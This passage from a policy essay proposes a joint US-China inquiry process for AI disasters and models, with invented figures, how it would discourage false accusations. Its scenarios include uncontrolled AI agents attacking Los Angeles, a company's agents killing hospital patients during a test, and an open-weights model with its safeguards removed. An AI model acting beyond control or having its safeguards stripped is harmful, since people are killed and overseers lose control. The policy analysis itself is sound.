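Seven days is a short deadline, given that Anthropic needed ten to map a campaign on its own servers and Ethiopia took 25 to publish its first findings on the 737 MAX crash. But the main purpose of the deadline is to lower G, because a president can put off reporters' questions for a week by pointing to the date of the report, but probably not for a year.

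**Cause would be separate from liability.** The team would establish what happened, and courts or other bodies would decide who owed compensation or had broken international law. Engineers would then have less reason to stay silent. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that autonomous AI does not change the main legal tests, which apply whether a person or a machine acted. The test for private groups remains demanding.

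In the eleven cyber operations studied, technical attribution was fairly strong, but legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. The study chose operations that people had already attributed to states, so it provides little evidence about how often investigators succeed. It still suggests that a technical finding alone will not lead to punishment.

Separating the two limits what a report can conclude. The MH17 safety report, for example, could not identify who had fired the missile. To reduce this problem, the team would have to state whether the evidence it had seen supported each specific public accusation. It could then find that no submitted evidence connected Beijing to the attack, without ruling on China's legal responsibility. This would raise r for false claims about facts but have little effect on it for claims about secret orders.

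**Published dissent** would replace the requirement for consensus, so no one could weaken a finding by withholding agreement. Any investigator or participating state could attach an objection of up to ten pages, and the team would print its reply alongside. Dissent can move r either way, because a finding that clears China is more convincing if the American members could have objected and did not, and less convincing if they did.

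With **no veto over continuation**, the inquiry would run until it published its final report, unless two-thirds of participating states voted to end it. The governments would pay two years of costs in advance. This clause protects r by preventing vetoes like Russia's on Syria.

### The three situations, with and without the arrangement

The figures below are invented. L is 30 throughout, and p is the leader's estimate that the accusation is true.

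| Accusation | p | Without: G, r | Result of accusing now | With: G, r | Result of accusing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an attack of unknown origin, "China attacked us" | 0.3 | 10, 0.2 | +5.8 | 6, 0.4 | −2.4 |
| After a domestic system fails, "foreign saboteurs did this" | 0.1 | 10, 0.3 | +1.9 | 6, 0.8 | −15.6 |
| After harm from a Chinese open-weights model, "Beijing did this" | 0.1 | 8, 0.1 | +5.3 | 7, 0.2 | +1.6 |

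In RAND's **Los Angeles attack**, the deaths would be enough to start the inquiry. Cloud companies would freeze the rented machines that the agents were using, and investigators would examine captured vehicles and drones. The statement on the seventh day might report only that the agents ran on an altered model in several countries and that nobody yet knew who had started them, but by about then the players learned that no one controlled the agents. Under the arrangement, Chinese specialists would already be on the team and both governments would hear the news together, whereas without it a president who had accused China would have to ask it for help. The assumed rise in r is modest because the attackers may have used their own computers and left few records.

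Suppose that an American company's agents disable hospitals during a test, patients die, and the company suspects foreign tampering. Without an outside inquiry, the company would control the only records that could show whether it was right. Under the arrangement, it would have to freeze those records within a day, including any alerts its staff had ignored, and investigators could look for signs of an intruder before the first statement. The president and the company would both know that the logs might soon contradict a story about saboteurs, so the company might confess sooner. The arrangement works best in a case like this, because most of the evidence belongs to one company in the accuser's own country.

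Most foreigners would have no right to join that inquiry at first. But if the president blamed China, Beijing could demand to see the evidence. This would give the White House another reason to leave China out of its early statements, since few presidents would want Chinese officials questioning an American laboratory.

The attack on American hospitals with a Chinese open-weights model is the hardest of the three cases. Investigators can identify the model in the first week without a treaty. The arrangement would also give them records from the platform where somebody posted the altered version, and perhaps the developer's safety tests in China. In their first statement, they would report that the model was Chinese, that an unknown person had removed its safeguards, and that no evidence connected Beijing to the attack. Journalists could print this simple correction alongside claims that China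 was responsible.

A politician could still say that China's recklessness had killed Americans. Investigators can't refute that claim, because it is partly an argument about policy. With the invented numbers, the accusation still benefits the politician on balance, and would do so until the chance of refutation exceeded about 0.26.

### Leaders who ignore the inquiry

The agreement could not stop a determined president from accusing China on the first day. The United States punished Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun without waiting for investigators. According to VOA, Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

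The arrangement would matter more for a leader who was undecided. It would also give allies, legislators and officials a reason to hold back. Congress could strengthen it by requiring a president who asked for sanctions before the first statement to explain why the sanctions could not wait. A president who dislikes regulation might find an inquiry easier to accept than most AI agreements, because it would not restrict what American companies build.

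### Open weights and missing logs

If attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer has no logs to preserve. But cloud companies and platforms may have useful records, and attackers make mistakes, as those who attacked South Korea's banks and Taiwan's government did.

None of this would help against a careful group that owned its machines. Investigators would have to report, perhaps for years, that they did not know who was responsible. The chance of refutation would stay low, so the arrangement could work only by lowering G. Its effect would fade after the first report or two if the findings did not change.

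### Secret intelligence

Intelligence agencies will not show a Chinese investigator an intercepted Chinese message. They might show it to a retired judge from a friendly country, but Beijing would have little reason to trust that judge. The sealed panel may therefore never meet to review this kind of evidence.

The rule would still affect how governments use secrets. An accusing government could withhold its intelligence, but the investigators would then report that they could not test the accusation, and people could decide for themselves how much that mattered. The WHO faced the same difficulty with Covid-19.

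### The danger of waiting

The clauses restrict very little that a government would need to do during a week of caution, even if China had in fact attacked Los Angeles and delay could cause deaths. The government could disconnect machines, put its forces on alert, warn allies and tell Beijing privately what it suspected. It could even make a public accusation if it submitted its evidence within five days.

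The arrangement also puts much less pressure on a leader with good evidence. With the figures for the attack of unknown origin, where G is 6 and r is 0.4, a leader who puts the probability of China's guilt at 0.9 faces an expected loss of only 1.2 from accusing China, so the accusation has a net gain of 4.8. At a probability of 0.3, it has a net loss of 2.4.

An agreed investigation would still carry risks. A government may need to name an attacker publicly to deter a second strike. A guilty state with investigators on the team might also learn which clues to destroy, so the chair should be able to withhold leads from any state's members while a search is under way. The excluded members would object, possibly with good reason.

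### What each clause is worth, and whether it could pass

The table ranks the clauses by how much each would probably reduce false accusations. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely both governments would be to accept that clause if they were already negotiating a written agreement on AI incidents.

| Rank by effect | Clause | Main term it changes | Chance that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
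| 1 | Preservation of logs and weights | r | 50% |
| 2 | First factual statement on a fixed day | G | 45% |
| 3 | Named investigators | r | 25% |
| 4 | Rights and duties of states | L and r | 20% |
| 5 | No veto over continuation | r | 10% |
| 6 | Sealed handling of secrets | r | 15% |
| 7 | Automatic trigger | G and r | 40% |
| 8 | Published dissent | r, in either direction | 60% |
| 9 | Cause separate from liability | r | 80% |

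Preserving records is the first priority because every other investigator, including a domestic court or a journalist, depends on them. Governments would also find this fairly acceptable, since each could order its own companies to keep records without showing them to anyone. The next priority is the first statement about the disaster, because most of the pressure to accuse someone comes in the first days.

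Agreement is least likely where a government would have to let rivals see its secrets or give up the power to stop an inquiry. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that Beijing could allow outsiders to examine confidential weights, and Washington would probably be as reluctant. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Both governments could easily accept a ban on assigning liability because it would require almost no concessions from them, but for the same reason it would change little on its own.

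A first agreement could therefore consist of a trigger, a duty to preserve evidence and fixed dates on which each country's own investigators publish what they know. The two reports might differ, but they would cover the same questions and come out on the same day. Bessent and He could add these rules to the channel without settling the dispute over chips. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

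The United States could also do much of this alone, and Americans would be more likely to believe an American body than a joint one. Congress could create an AI accident board, like the National Transportation Safety Board, with the power to order American companies to preserve their records and a duty to report on the seventh day. The board could quickly expose a false story about sabotage at an American laboratory. It could do far less to clear a Chinese developer whose records were in Hangzhou or Beijing, because it would need China's consent to examine them.
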